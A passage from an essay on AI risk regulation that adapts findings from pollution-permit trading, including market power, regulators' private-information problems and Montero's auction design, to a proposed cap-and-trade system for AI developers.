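where *b* is the number of permits it buys (negative if it sells) and *s* is how much the price rises for each extra permit it holds. The cost of its last cut equals the market price only if *b* is zero. Hahn concludes that the market minimises total cost only if the regulator initially gives the large firm exactly as many permits as it will use.

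Suppose a large developer and many small ones must together cut ten permits' worth of risk. The large developer and the small ones as a group each face the same costs: the first cuts cost almost nothing, and each permit's worth removed raises the cost of the next by $10 million. The large developer is eight permits short. In a competitive market, it would cut five permits' worth and buy three permits at $50 million each, spending $275 million on cuts and permits combined. If it instead cuts six and buys two, the price falls to $40 million and it spends $260 million. The developer saves $15 million, but the total cost of everyone's safety work rises from $250 million to $260 million. A large seller would hold back permits to raise the price.

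The initial distribution of permits therefore affects cost as well as fairness. *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes giving companies computing allowances for free. A regulator that did the same with risk permits could accidentally create a dominant seller or buyer.

Losses from market power may be modest. Hahn estimated that one electricity company would hold 23 to 48 percent of the permits in a competitive Los Angeles market. Even if it were the only buyer and used its market power fully, costs would rise by no more than 10 percent. In the US sulphur dioxide market, four firms received 43 percent of the permits for 1995–99, but the two studies Montero reviews found no sign of market power. Neither study directly compared prices with the cost of cutting emissions.

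These results are less reassuring when only two or three developers trade. Hahn could not determine the outcome when a large buyer faces a large seller, because it depends on how they bargain. A developer might also buy permits it doesn't need to keep a rival from releasing a system. This would keep the summed risk below the cap, but the public would lose the competition and the rival's product.

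### Whether a well-informed regulator needs a market

Krupnick and colleagues observed that a regulator with enough information to divide permits correctly among zones would hardly need a market. The objection seems even stronger for AI. A regulator that knew every system's effect on total risk could give each one a limit and ban trading.

But the objection applies only if the regulator also knows what each cut would cost, and the regulator doesn't need that information under receptor permits or offsets. Hahn points out that companies often keep their methods for reducing pollution secret, and AI developers likewise know more than a regulator about what further safeguards would cost them. If the regulator asked, each developer would have a reason to exaggerate its costs in the hope of a looser limit.

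Trading uses this private knowledge, but exchange rates can cancel the benefit. In the opening example, cutting the probability of catastrophe by a tenth of a point cost one developer $10 million and the other $50 million. At an exchange rate of five to one, the first developer would have to make five of these cuts, for $50 million, to spare the other a single cut that costs the same, so the trade would save nothing.

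Pollution studies confirm that trading is not always cheaper than conventional rules. Tietenberg reports that conventional rules for nitrogen dioxide in Chicago cost 42 percent as much as a single trading pool that met the same air-quality limits. For particulates in the lower Delaware Valley, conventional rules cost 11 times as much as the pool.

Limits that developers cannot trade have another advantage when certificates are unreliable, because permits can't be transferred to systems whose risk the regulator has underestimated. And if A and B repaired their shared weakness, total risk would fall to 1.4 percent and stay there, because they would have no permits to sell. But having no permits to sell would also give them less incentive to make the repair.

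Limits on individual systems also do not limit the number of systems. If each may carry a 0.5 percent risk, ten independent systems can create a total risk of almost 5 percent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists an unsolved problem of finding risk measures that are comparable and also capture how risk accumulates across many systems.

An auction could reveal developers' costs without a continuous market. In Montero's design, each firm states what it would pay for different numbers of permits. The regulator gives the permits to the firms that value them most, and each winner pays what its permits would have been worth to the other firms. If C wins a permit for which the next bidder offered $40 million, C pays $40 million regardless of its own bid, so it gains nothing by misstating its costs. The method works even with a few large bidders.

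Montero applied the auction in a numerical exercise to three paper mills and two sewage plants on Chile's Bío-Bío River, adjusting each source's pollution for its location and water flow. A uniform standard would have cost them $11.7 million a year, compared with $3.8 million for the cuts chosen through the auction. The firms would also have paid about $2.5 million for permits, most of which the regulator could refund without giving them a reason to lie. An AI regulator could hold such an auction every year and ban resale. The auction would give developers a reason to report their costs honestly, but the regulator would still have to work out how dangerous each system was.
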